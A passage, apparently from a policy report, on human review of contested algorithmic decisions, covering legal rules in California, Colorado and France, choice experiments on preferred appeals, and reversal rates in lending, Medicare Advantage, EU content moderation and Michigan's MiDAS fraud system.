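Suppose 1,000 people contest their refusals, and 300 of the refusals are wrong. Of these people, 400 narrowly missed the cut-off, and 220 of them were wrongly refused. The other 600 missed it by a wide margin, and 80 of them were wrongly refused. A reviewer who doesn't see the algorithm's score applies the same standard of evidence to every file, and overturns 70 per cent of wrong refusals and 10 per cent of correct ones. If she sees the score, she demands less evidence from the narrow misses and more from the others. Among the narrow misses,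 she then overturns 84 per cent of wrong refusals and 20 per cent of correct ones. Among the others, she overturns 50 per cent of wrong refusals and 4 per cent of correct ones.

| | Narrow misses | Wide misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested refusals | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| Wrong outcomes if she doesn't see the score | 84 | 76 | 160 |
| Wrong outcomes if she uses the score as a guide | 71 | 61 | 132 |

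The score prevents 28 wrong outcomes here by showing the reviewer where to be more careful, even though she is no better at reading files. This benefit disappears if the score contains the error the borrower is complaining about. For example, when a stranger's missed payments have lowered a score by 150 points, the wide margin makes the refusal look safe. The lender should correct the data and recalculate the score before showing it to the reviewer.

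The score also helps less if the reviewer is already better than the model at the question, or if she can't tell when she is. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people alone outperformed the AI, perhaps because they also knew better when to trust it.

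For the borrower at 592, the model's score draws on more information about missed payments than the reviewer has, but she knows more about the job. A sensible reviewer would use the score to inform her about missed payments and decide for herself how much the job should change it.

### What California, Colorado and France require

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. It concludes that people generally can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they start using it. His argument applies mainly to oversight of original decisions, but a right to review can give the same false reassurance if the reviewer simply agrees with the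 algorithm's output.

California's rules on automated decisions require a human who hears an appeal to analyse the software's output along with other relevant information. The reviewer must also know how to interpret the output and have the authority to change the decision. A business that uses software to make a significant decision must normally let people opt out, but it can offer this appeal instead. The rules cover only software that replaces or largely replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act, but many systems may fall outside them.

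Colorado puts more weight on the other evidence. The Colorado General Assembly defined "meaningful human review" as a review by someone who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision and who:

- considers relevant, available primary evidence, meaning the underlying facts and documents;
- has training in conducting the review;
- "does not default to the system output";
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

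The last requirement doesn't extend to source code, model weights or other trade secrets. Together, the four requirements describe a reviewer who understands the score but makes up her own mind. The legislature didn't specify how to tell whether a reviewer has defaulted to the software's output. A reviewer might agree with 95 per cent of the software's refusals because she is following it or because that many are correct.

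French law has a narrower rule. Under Article 47 of the Data Protection Act of 1978, a public authority may automate some individual decisions, but it may not decide an administrative appeal solely on the basis of automated processing of personal data. The Constitutional Council noted this safeguard in 2018 when it upheld the wider use of algorithms in public administration. An official has to take part in deciding the appeal but may read the algorithm's output first and give it a good deal of weight. The rule doesn't cover private lenders.

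| | What the reviewer must do with the output | Can the organisation withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Interpret and analyse it | No |
| Colorado | Understand how it arose and not default to it | Perhaps the score, but not the information about how it arose |
| France (public authorities) | Not decide on automated processing alone | Yes |

None of the three appears to regulate the order in which the reviewer receives information. An organisation could therefore have her record her own view before she sees the output and its factors. She could still analyse the output, as California requires, and it would be easier to show that she didn't default to it, as Colorado requires.

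### Colorado's rules, from draft to adoption

The Colorado Department of Law set out the definition in its August 2026 draft. Where feasible, the reviewer may not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Senior managers may not steer her, and the business must protect her from retaliation. She needs enough knowledge of the subject to recognise when more evidence would be useful. Her reasons must concern the evidence in the case and may not simply repeat the system's general logic.

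The business would also have to record when the review happened, what evidence the reviewer had, whether she had access to the system's main factors, and why she upheld or changed the outcome. These records could show that a reviewer accepted the system's output by default, which the outcome alone would not show. If the timestamps show that a reviewer opened a 30-page file and confirmed the refusal 40 seconds later, she can hardly have considered the evidence.

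The draft bars automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review, so the reviewer's software presumably may not give her a new score or recommendation. The ban can hardly cover the original output, since under the act she is expected to understand it. The act also exempts tools that only summarise, organise or translate information, so a reviewer may apparently use a language model to summarise the borrower's file. But a summary that leaves out the employment contract will influence her as much as a score would.

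Some of the draft's examples fit the act better than others. In one, a landlord's software predicts that a tenant won't pay her rent, although she has always paid on time and her data are correct. The reviewer notices the conflict and has the system audited. If the company can't fix the fault, it must make a new decision based on the primary evidence. In the store-card example, the reviewer only checks the system and the score, so it is hard to see how they have considered primary evidence or avoided defaulting to the output.

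A business must provide a review only where it is commercially reasonable. The draft lists factors for judging this, such as the harm to the person, the value of looking at the primary evidence, the cost and the size of the business. It presumes a review is reasonable when the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need. Under the adopted rules, a business that declines a review still bears the burden of proof and, according to National Law Review, must support its position with specific evidence.

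More than sixty comments led to an interim draft on 6 October, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Its main addition was a presumption about the original decision. The act covers software only if its output materially influences a decision. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains that the interim draft presumed such influence whenever a decision-maker saw a score or recommendation and the decision matched it, even if the decision-maker was a manager who had also interviewed every candidate and read their files.

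Businesses objected. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption and give companies at least twelve months to comply. He suggested that if the department preferred to phase in the duties, it should start with the highest-impact ones, such as human review. The privacy group EPIC, together with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called for stronger rules.

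Legal 500 reports that participants at the 26 October hearing also asked whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome. The August draft had treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. That is weak evidence, because a careless reviewer could overturn sound refusals that a careful reviewer would confirm.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes from the rules the department adopted in November. The rules still ban AI assistance in the review, and still presume that the output influenced the decision if the business looks at a score or ranking before or during it. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the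 employer has decided against the output also counts. An employer can't rebut the presumption if a manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

The admissions experiment suggests that this presumption will sometimes be wrong, because experts can see a score without being swayed by it. But it makes sense to put the burden on the employer, because an applicant cannot prove what a manager was thinking, while the employer can keep records.

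The presumption may also encourage employers to hide scores from the people who decide, or to reveal them only after the decision. That would reduce automation bias in the original decision, but it might also take the decision outside the act. A rejected applicant would then lose her right under the act to human review.

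## What kind of review affected people prefer

Legislators in California, Colorado and France have each decided what kind of review to give the people affected. Researchers have asked people which kind they would choose, usually after describing an imaginary rejection. Most people would take a human reviewer, a new decision, a quick answer and a low fee if they could have them all, so researchers can learn their priorities only when people have to give something up.

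### How a choice experiment works

In a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, researchers describe two options side by side and ask which one the person prefers. The refused borrower might have to choose between these two reviews:

| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A loan officer | A second algorithm |
| What the reviewer does | Checks for mistakes | Decides afresh |
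| Fee | 50 euros | None |

If she picks B, she may want a fresh decision, or she may only want to save 50 euros. The researchers therefore vary each feature at random and collect thousands of choices. Reviews by a loan officer and reviews by an algorithm are then equally likely to be free and equally likely to involve a fresh decision. If people choose the loan officer's reviews 60 per cent of the time and the algorithm's 40 per cent, the type of reviewer accounts for the 20-percentage-point difference.

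The size of an effect depends on the range of values the researchers offer. For example, a fee will seem unimportant if it varies between 5 and 10 euros, but will probably outweigh everything else if it varies between 5 and 500.

The average can also hide what the majority wants, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer a human reviewer but care more about the fee, while the other 40 prefer an algorithm and care about that most. If there are two possible fees and two kinds of reviewer, a human reviewer raises the first group's chance of choosing a review by 25 points and lowers the second group's by 50. On average, a human reviewer lowers the chance by five points (0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5), even though most people prefer one.

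### Choosing a review of a university's decision

In October 2025, Lyons, Miller and Velloso published a choice experiment on reviews of university admissions decisions. Four years earlier, they had left decision-makers to settle whether a reviewer should make a new decision, but this time they asked people. The reviews differed in five features: who carried out the review, how independent it was, how the reviewer communicated with the applicant, the style of review, and the cost.

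People preferred a human reviewer who made a fresh decision and communicated with them directly. They also wanted the review to be affordable.

Few laws promise all of this. A hearing before the Australian tribunal comes close, because the member decides afresh and can question the applicant.

Rejected university applicants' preference for a fresh decision is understandable, because a second decision can hardly leave them worse off, whether or not the first was right. Even people who thought the algorithm was accurate might choose a fresh decision for this reason. Admissions decisions also depend on judgment, so an applicant can reasonably hope that another person will see her application differently. Someone disputing the amount of a benefit debt, however, might be content with a reviewer who corrects the sum.

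The preferred review is also expensive, and if applicants pay a low fee, the university has to pay the rest. A low fee may attract more weak cases, which makes a fresh decision more likely to introduce mistakes.

### Do job seekers want appeals only to correct mistakes?

People might want a review because it could correct a mistake, or because they think an employer owes them one even if its decisions are usually right. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tried to separate these reasons. They recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through Prolific, an online panel. Each person chose eight times between two hiring systems, picking the one they would prefer to be evaluated by.

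The systems differed in who made the decision and in whether they wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. They also differed in whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after a rejection (which the researchers called an appeal), or an independent audit for bias.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in its chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
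|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from AI, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 |

People valued having a human involved in the original decision about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They valued an appeal roughly half as much. They valued the audit least, perhaps because a rejected applicant can't use it to reopen her own case.

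Job seekers' preference for a human who sees every application was only three points stronger than their preference for a human who decides after AI screening, and it didn't grow as wrongful rejections became more common. The two arrangements offer very different protection, because no human sees the applications that AI rejects at screening. Many participants may have responded to the words "human decides" without working out which applications would reach the human.

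The main test was whether an appeal became more attractive as the system made more mistakes. Suppose that people value an appeal only because it corrects errors, that every wrongly rejected applicant appeals, and that 70 per cent of them succeed. The appeal would then reduce wrongful rejections from 10 to 3 per cent in the most accurate system and from 30 to 9 per cent in the least accurate. In the experiment, each extra percentage point of error made participants about 1.4 percentage points less likely to choose a system. By this rough calculation, adding an appeal should have made them about 10 points more likely to choose the most accurate system and about 30 points more likely to choose the least accurate.

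It was worth about 15 points in both. Its value changed by only 0.1 points across the range of error rates (90 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 2.2). Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change of less than five points as negligible. By that standard, the changes in the value of the bias audit and of the option of a human evaluation from the start were also negligible.

The results for human involvement in the original decision did not fit the error-correction explanation, which predicts that people value it more when the system makes more errors. Its value was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20 per cent and 23.9 at 30 per cent. The decline was not statistically significant under a different statistical model, so it is weak evidence that people care less about human involvement when a system makes more errors.

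The researchers' conclusion that job seekers value procedures partly for their own sake, for example because an appeal treats them with respect, is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Participants weren't told how often appeals succeed, and they may have assumed that an employer with a poor system also runs poor appeals. If they assumed that appeals corrected every wrongful rejection by the best system but only a third of those by the worst, error correction alone would make the appeal equally valuable in both. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate suggested.

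Under either explanation, an employer won't make applicants care less about losing their appeal by making the software more accurate, at least within this range.

### Participation, speed and control

In an earlier choice experiment, reported in *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso (2022) asked people about reviews of a refused loan. The results suggested that the type of review and the time it took mattered more than who carried it out, as Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) report in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Participants thought the fairest review was one that let them add new information, because it gave them a voice.

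This is consistent with the 2025 result, since people can prefer a human reviewer but still give one up for a faster answer or a chance to take part. However, wanting a faster answer does conflict with wanting a fresh decision, because a fresh decision takes longer than a correction.

*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) examines why people prefer human reviewers. It proposes that people want control over the process so that they are more likely to get the result they want, and that they expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In psychology, "desire for control" is a trait, the extent to which someone wants to control the events in her life. In an online study, participants with a stronger desire for control also had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interacting with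 the reviewer because it would let them influence her and make sure she understood them.

Letting applicants talk to a reviewer can make decisions more or less accurate. The borrower who explains her new job helps the reviewer understand her case, but a persuasive applicant can win the reviewer's sympathy and get a loan he can't repay. Both would prefer a reviewer they can talk to, so the preference doesn't show which outcome is more common. This kind of review may also favour people who argue well.

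People's wish for control seems to be only partly about the result. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which people judged a procedure fairer if they had been able to speak, even if they spoke too late to change the decision. They also cite an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), in which people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by amounts too small to improve them much.

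The preference for humans isn't universal either. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article by Bambauer and Risch, found that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker in a range of typical scenarios, especially when the algorithm had some practical advantage. However, these scenarios concerned the original decision, and an applicant could sensibly want fast, cheap software to make that decision and a person to review a refusal.

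### Preferring a review and finding it fair

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested whether offering an appeal makes social media moderation decisions seem fairer. A large online experiment compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. None of them made people think the decision process was fairer.

Yurrita and colleagues got a different result in 2023. They had 267 participants each read one of 24 versions of a story about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose loan application had been refused after an algorithmic assessment. In some versions, Kim had no right to contest the refusal. In others, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would decide again. In the rest, a different person would make a completely new decision using only the information Kim had already provided.

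Participants rated the procedure as fairer when Kim could contest the refusal, but the difference between the two kinds of appeal was not statistically significant. The first kind allows new evidence but keeps the same decision-maker, while the second brings in a new decision-maker who can't consider new evidence. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of a fresh decision. No participant read about a review that combined new evidence with a new human decision-maker, which is what the borrower with the new job needs.

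Part of the gain in fairness comes from how the researchers measured it. They averaged answers to seven questions about the procedure, one of which was about whether Kim could appeal, and the appeal had by far its largest effect there. It had less effect on whether participants thought Kim had a voice or any influence over the outcome. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average answers were negative in every version:

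| Kim's options after the refusal | Kim had a voice | Kim could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Add information, and the same system decides again | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| A different person makes a new decision on the same information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

These figures help reconcile the choice experiments with the fairness studies. A person can prefer a review that includes an appeal over one that doesn't, and still think that neither gives her much say. Participants in the hiring experiment chose between two systems and could not reject both.

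Direct comparison also makes differences easier to notice. In the 2022 loan study, each participant saw several kinds of review and found the one with new information fairest. Kim's participants each saw only one kind. The public administration researcher Nagtegaal found a similar pattern among public employees. For complex tasks, they favoured decisions made jointly by a person and an algorithm only when they could compare the options.

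The comparisons are more useful to a lender deciding which of two reviews to offer. The separate ratings are a better guide to whether refused applicants will feel fairly treated, because a real applicant encounters only her own lender's process.

It is less clear why an appeal improved the ratings for Kim's bank but not for social media. Participants in the bank's no-appeal version were told there was no time for appeals, which may have drawn attention to the lack of a right to appeal and lowered the ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people who wrote appeals objected to wider matters, such as the moderation system's inconsistency and the use of automation. An appeal about one post doesn't address those objections.

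Studies of human involvement in the original decision also conflict. In Kim's story, having a bank employee check the decisions the algorithm was uncertain about made no difference to fairness ratings. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a clear difference in a scenario about illegal holiday rentals. They told 223 participants either that software would automatically send a warning letter to a property owner or that a civil servant would evaluate the software's output and decide whether to send one. Those told about the civil servant considered the arrangement more capable and more benevolent, and rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

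The researchers suggest that the type of human involvement explains the difference. The bank employee supervised an algorithm that made most decisions alone, whereas the civil servant had the final say in every case. Another possible explanation is that the researchers asked about the decision-maker's qualities before fairness, which may have made participants think harder about the human. If the first explanation is right, people might also distinguish between a reviewer who decides and one who only checks the software, but neither study tested this. Even with the civil servant, the average rating for benevolence was below zero.

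### Imaginary rejections and real ones

None of these studies measured whether the reviews people preferred would lead to more accurate decisions. A participant can't tell from a short description how many wrong refusals a reviewer would overturn, or how many correct ones. To find out, researchers would need to have reviewers decide cases with known answers.

The appeals were also imaginary, so the job seekers didn't have to write a complaint, wait for a reply or risk annoying an employer. Real applicants might appeal less often than these choices suggest, and they may put up with systems they disapprove of because they need a job. In the hiring study, participants' average intention to apply to employers that use AI was 3.24 on a five-point scale, while their belief that such employers had the right to decide this way averaged 2.85.

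People who have faced real decisions describe obstacles that are missed when study participants simply choose between two descriptions. *Contestability on the Margins* reports on marginalised people in the United States and India who had applied for public services. They needed an explanation to contest a refusal, but an explanation wasn't enough, because some were afraid to contest and others lacked access to legal knowledge. The researchers also question whether human review is enough to hold an algorithmic system to account. People who distrust their local officials may have little reason to prefer a human reviewer.

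In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) asked people from communities that had had trouble with social media moderation to design ways of contesting it. The participants wanted better communication, which fits the later preference for direct contact with a reviewer. They also wanted more compassion and representation of people like themselves. The admissions study could not measure preferences for either, because neither was among the five features in its choice experiment.

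A lender could test which kind of review people prefer by offering refused applicants either a correction within a week or a fresh decision within a month, and recording which they choose. It would have to explain both options clearly, and the results would still leave out applicants too discouraged to reply.

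## Reversal rates and what happens after a review

A lender that offers reviews can easily calculate its reversal rate, the share of reviewed refusals that its reviewers change. Campaigners, companies and regulators quote such rates as evidence about the original decisions, but the rates also depend on who asked for a review and how the reviewers decided.

### From 5 per cent wrong to 31 per cent reversed

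Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 500 of them wrongly. One in five of the wrongly refused applicants appeals (100 people), as does one in fifty of the others (190 people). The reviewer from the earlier examples decides each case afresh and reverses 70 per cent of wrong refusals and 10 per cent of correct ones. She therefore reverses 70 refusals in the first group and 19 in the second, or 89 of the 290 appeals.

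The reviewer reversed 31 per cent of the refusals she reviewed, although only 5 per cent of all refusals were wrong. A critic could misread the reversal rate as evidence that the lender gets almost a third of its refusals wrong, and the lender could play down its errors by saying that it had to change fewer than 1 per cent of them. Neither figure shows how many wrong refusals remain. There are 430, of which 400 were never appealed and 30 were appealed but the reviewer missed the error. Of the 89 reversals, 19 were mistakes.

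The next table compares this lender with two others that also refuse 10,000 people.

| | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender above | 500 | 290 | 89 | 31% | 430 |
| Same model and appeals, but the reviewer only corrects specific mistakes (20% of wrong refusals, no correct ones) | 500 | 290 | 20 | 7% | 480 |
| Worse model, with one in twenty of all refused applicants appealing | 2,000 | 500 | 110 | 22% | 1,930 |

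The second lender has the lowest reversal rate because its reviewer does less. The third lender wrongly refuses four times as many applicants as the first but has a lower reversal rate, because those applicants are no more likely to appeal than its other refused applicants.

In the notation of the error formula, the reversal rate is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. A lender that has measured *s* and *f* by testing its reviewer can use the reversal rate to calculate *p*, the share of contested refusals that were wrong. Here *p* is about 34 per cent, which matches the 100 wrong refusals among the 290. This estimate doesn't cover the 9,710 people who didn't appeal, so the lender has to re-examine some of their cases too if it wants to know how many were wrongly refused.

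### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Medicare Advantage plans are privately run versions of Medicare, the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. For many services, a doctor must get the insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorisation. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the outcomes that insurers reported to the government. In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients, or doctors acting for them, appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed.

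At this stage the patient appeals to the insurer itself, which can approve all, part or none of the care. Insurers overturned about 380,000 denials, while about 3.6 million went uncontested. KFF cautions that some of the original requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. In those cases, a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the first refusal was wrong.

The federal health department's inspector general examined a sample of denials, whether or not anyone had appealed them. According to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026), 13 per cent of them met the coverage criteria of original Medicare. This is compatible with a reversal rate of over 80 per cent on appeal, because the overturned appeals made up only about 9 per cent of all denials in 2024. The comparison is rough because the inspector general's sample was from an earlier year.

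Reversal rates also vary between insurers. Centene overturned 95.5 per cent of appealed denials, and Kaiser 51.0 per cent. Kaiser also had the smallest share of denials appealed, at 1.6 per cent. It generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may know better what it will approve. Patients can't tell from these rates which insurer makes fewer bad denials.

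The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) reports a Bloomberg analysis of 2025 data from five large insurers, covering most of their Medicare, Medicaid and Affordable Care Act plans. Patients won about half of their appeals. This rate is lower than the earlier one for Medicare Advantage, but that doesn't show that Medicare Advantage denials improved, because the newer data also include Medicaid, which serves people on low incomes, and Affordable Care Act plans.

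None of these figures, including the 80.7 per cent reversal rate, separates decisions that relied on algorithms from those that didn't, so the size of the part algorithms play is unknown. Insurers maintain that AI never denies care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles medical billing for hospitals and doctors, accepts that this is technically true but explains that software approves the straightforward requests and selects which of the others a clinician will scrutinise. A 2023 federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's circumstances, and not on software that ignores them.

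An algorithm has a more definite role in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care she should need after leaving hospital. The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* identifies the complaint as the source of the 90 per cent error rate that many social media posts attribute to the tool. If both figures in the complaint are right, out of every 100,000 denials the insurer reversed about 180, upheld about 20 and never reconsidered the other 99,800.

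The same newsletter cites a federal investigation of appeals over stays in skilled-nursing facilities. Plans reversed about 95 per cent of the appealed denials overall and 97 per cent of those processed by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool. The two-point gap is weak evidence that the algorithm made denials worse. The newsletter's stronger evidence is an internal target for 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. Decisions made under that target would be algorithmic even if an employee signed every denial.

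### Content decisions under the Digital Services Act

Social media users in the EU can contest a platform's decision in two ways under the Digital Services Act. Article 20 requires platforms to run an internal complaints system and bars them from deciding complaints solely by automated means. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Both routes are open to people whose posts or accounts the platform has restricted. They are also open to people whose reports of illegal content the platform has rejected, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

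In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These totals include decisions by software and by human moderators. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions. An internal reviewer can restore a post that didn't break those terms, but a user who thinks the terms themselves are unfair is unlikely to succeed.

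Out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes they closed in the same half-year. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, published later and more detailed figures in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Users wanted an account restored in 44 per cent of the eligible disputes and their own content restored in 16 per cent. In 39 per cent, a person or organisation wanted the platform to remove somebody else's content.

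The centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. They can disagree with the platform but can't compel it to act. They saw the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them (59 per cent).

The centre decided most cases without seeing the content. If a platform doesn't supply it within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, and it did so 7,378 times, in 72 per cent of its decisions. Counting these as reversals would raise the rate from 59 to 88 per cent. The centre sensibly reports them separately, because a default shows only that the platform failed to send the content. Platforms sent content least often when users had lost accounts, in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. The centre overturned about a third of the suspensions it could examine.

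The 59 per cent also reflects who brought the disputes. Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that the centre decided after seeing the content, and won 68 per cent of them. Such groups know the platforms' rules and choose posts that seem to break them, so their success rate can't be applied to everything a platform leaves online.

### What Michigan found when it reopened every case

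In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to process unemployment benefits and detect fraud. The system compared claims with employers' records and could find someone guilty of fraud without any employee's involvement. Penalties were up to four times the original amount. According to Government Technology, the system also reopened claims from as far back as 2007, so some people had to account for weeks they had worked years earlier.

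A state audit in February 2016 found that judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings appealed to them, as FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports. The other 92 per cent included findings that judges had modified, dismissed or sent back to the agency, as well as those they had reversed. The backlog of appeals of all kinds had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

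Few people had appealed, however. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify some people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time.

In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. It then re-examined some earlier cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of the first 22,427 (93 per cent), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called for a review of all the cases. The agency later agreed to carry one out.

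The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases. The agency re-examined the other 62,784, in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

| Cases | Number | Fraud findings not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals covered by the 2016 audit | Not given in press reports | 92%, including cases sent back |
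| Not appealed, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Not appealed, begun by computer and referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases not appealed | 62,784 | 70% |

The appeals had overstated the overall error rate only moderately, as selection would predict, but they had greatly understated the number of people affected. Even if every appeal had succeeded, only 4,955 findings would have been cleared. The re-examination reversed about 44,000 more, and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the same total. Most people in Michigan who didn't appeal had also been wrongly accused.

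Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone. Some of the difference may be due to the types of cases involved, since the software selected which ones to refer. The error rate for findings that involved an investigator was still 44 per cent, which is very high for accusations that a trained employee had looked at.

The agency stated that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. For them, the reversal removed the accusation and the penalty, but not necessarily the debt.

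An earlier progress report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), breaks down the reasons for 6,872 reversals among the cases that had involved staff. In 72 per cent, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the claimant had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Australia's debt scheme involved a similar mistake with annual income. The US Department of Labor later disallowed Michigan's averaging, and the agency then reversed such findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures. In another 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 per cent, the agency had received relevant information after its decision but had not considered it.

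A single rule therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of these reversals. Judges hearing appeals one at a time could reject the rule's results, but somebody had to compare many cases to see how often the rule led to a reversal.

### Repairing the loss and finding the cause

Suppose the reviewer approves the loan for the borrower with 592 points. While she waited, she borrowed 10,000 euros elsewhere for two months, at 14 per cent interest a year instead of the lender's 8. The delay cost her 100 euros, which the approval doesn't refund. Other losses are larger and harder to value in money, such as a lost home or a course of treatment that began too late. Michigan refunded 20.8 million dollars, but it owed many people no refund because it had never collected their penalties. A refund also couldn't undo a bankruptcy or the loss of a job offer caused by the accusation. In 2022 the state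 agreed to pay another 20 million dollars to settle a class action over the system.

If the lender deletes the namesake's missed payment only from its own file, the entry remains at the credit bureau, and another lender may refuse the borrower because of it. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects someone's data to inform those it has passed the data to, where feasible, but not the company that supplied it. The reviewer should therefore report the error to the bureau, or at least give the borrower written confirmation that she can send. Platforms also keep records that can affect later decisions. After TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the post and deleting the "strike" against the user, which could have counted towards another suspension. TikTok reported that it had done so.

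Many reversals are not carried out. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three civil society groups' disputes but knew of only a handful that the platforms had implemented.

Once the borrower's case is settled, the lender can look for others like it. A stranger's payment ended up in her file because a program had matched records by name, and a search for files with the same name but different dates of birth may find more such errors. Stopping the faulty process doesn't correct its past decisions. Michigan's computer stopped deciding fraud cases alone in 2015, but tens of thousands of its findings stood until the agency reopened them.

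The last step is to change the model or the rule. In its draft guidance, the UK regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to monitor and analyse the results of human reviews. It warns that if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the system may have faults that the organisation needs to fix. This advice is sound if the organisation treats the reversal rate as a reason to investigate. The lender with a 31 per cent reversal rate was wrong in only 5 per cent of its refusals, and the one with a 7 per cent rate was no more accurate. The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the rate. If 60 of the 89 reversals concern the same credit bureau, the lender can investigate that bureau's data first.

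If a developer retrained the model on the reversed cases and treated each reversal as the right answer, the model would learn some of the reviewer's errors. In the example, 19 of the 89 reversals were mistakes. The model would also learn mostly from the kinds of people who appeal. Auditors can check whether the retrained model works better for everyone else.

### Two deadlines in the Platform Work Directive

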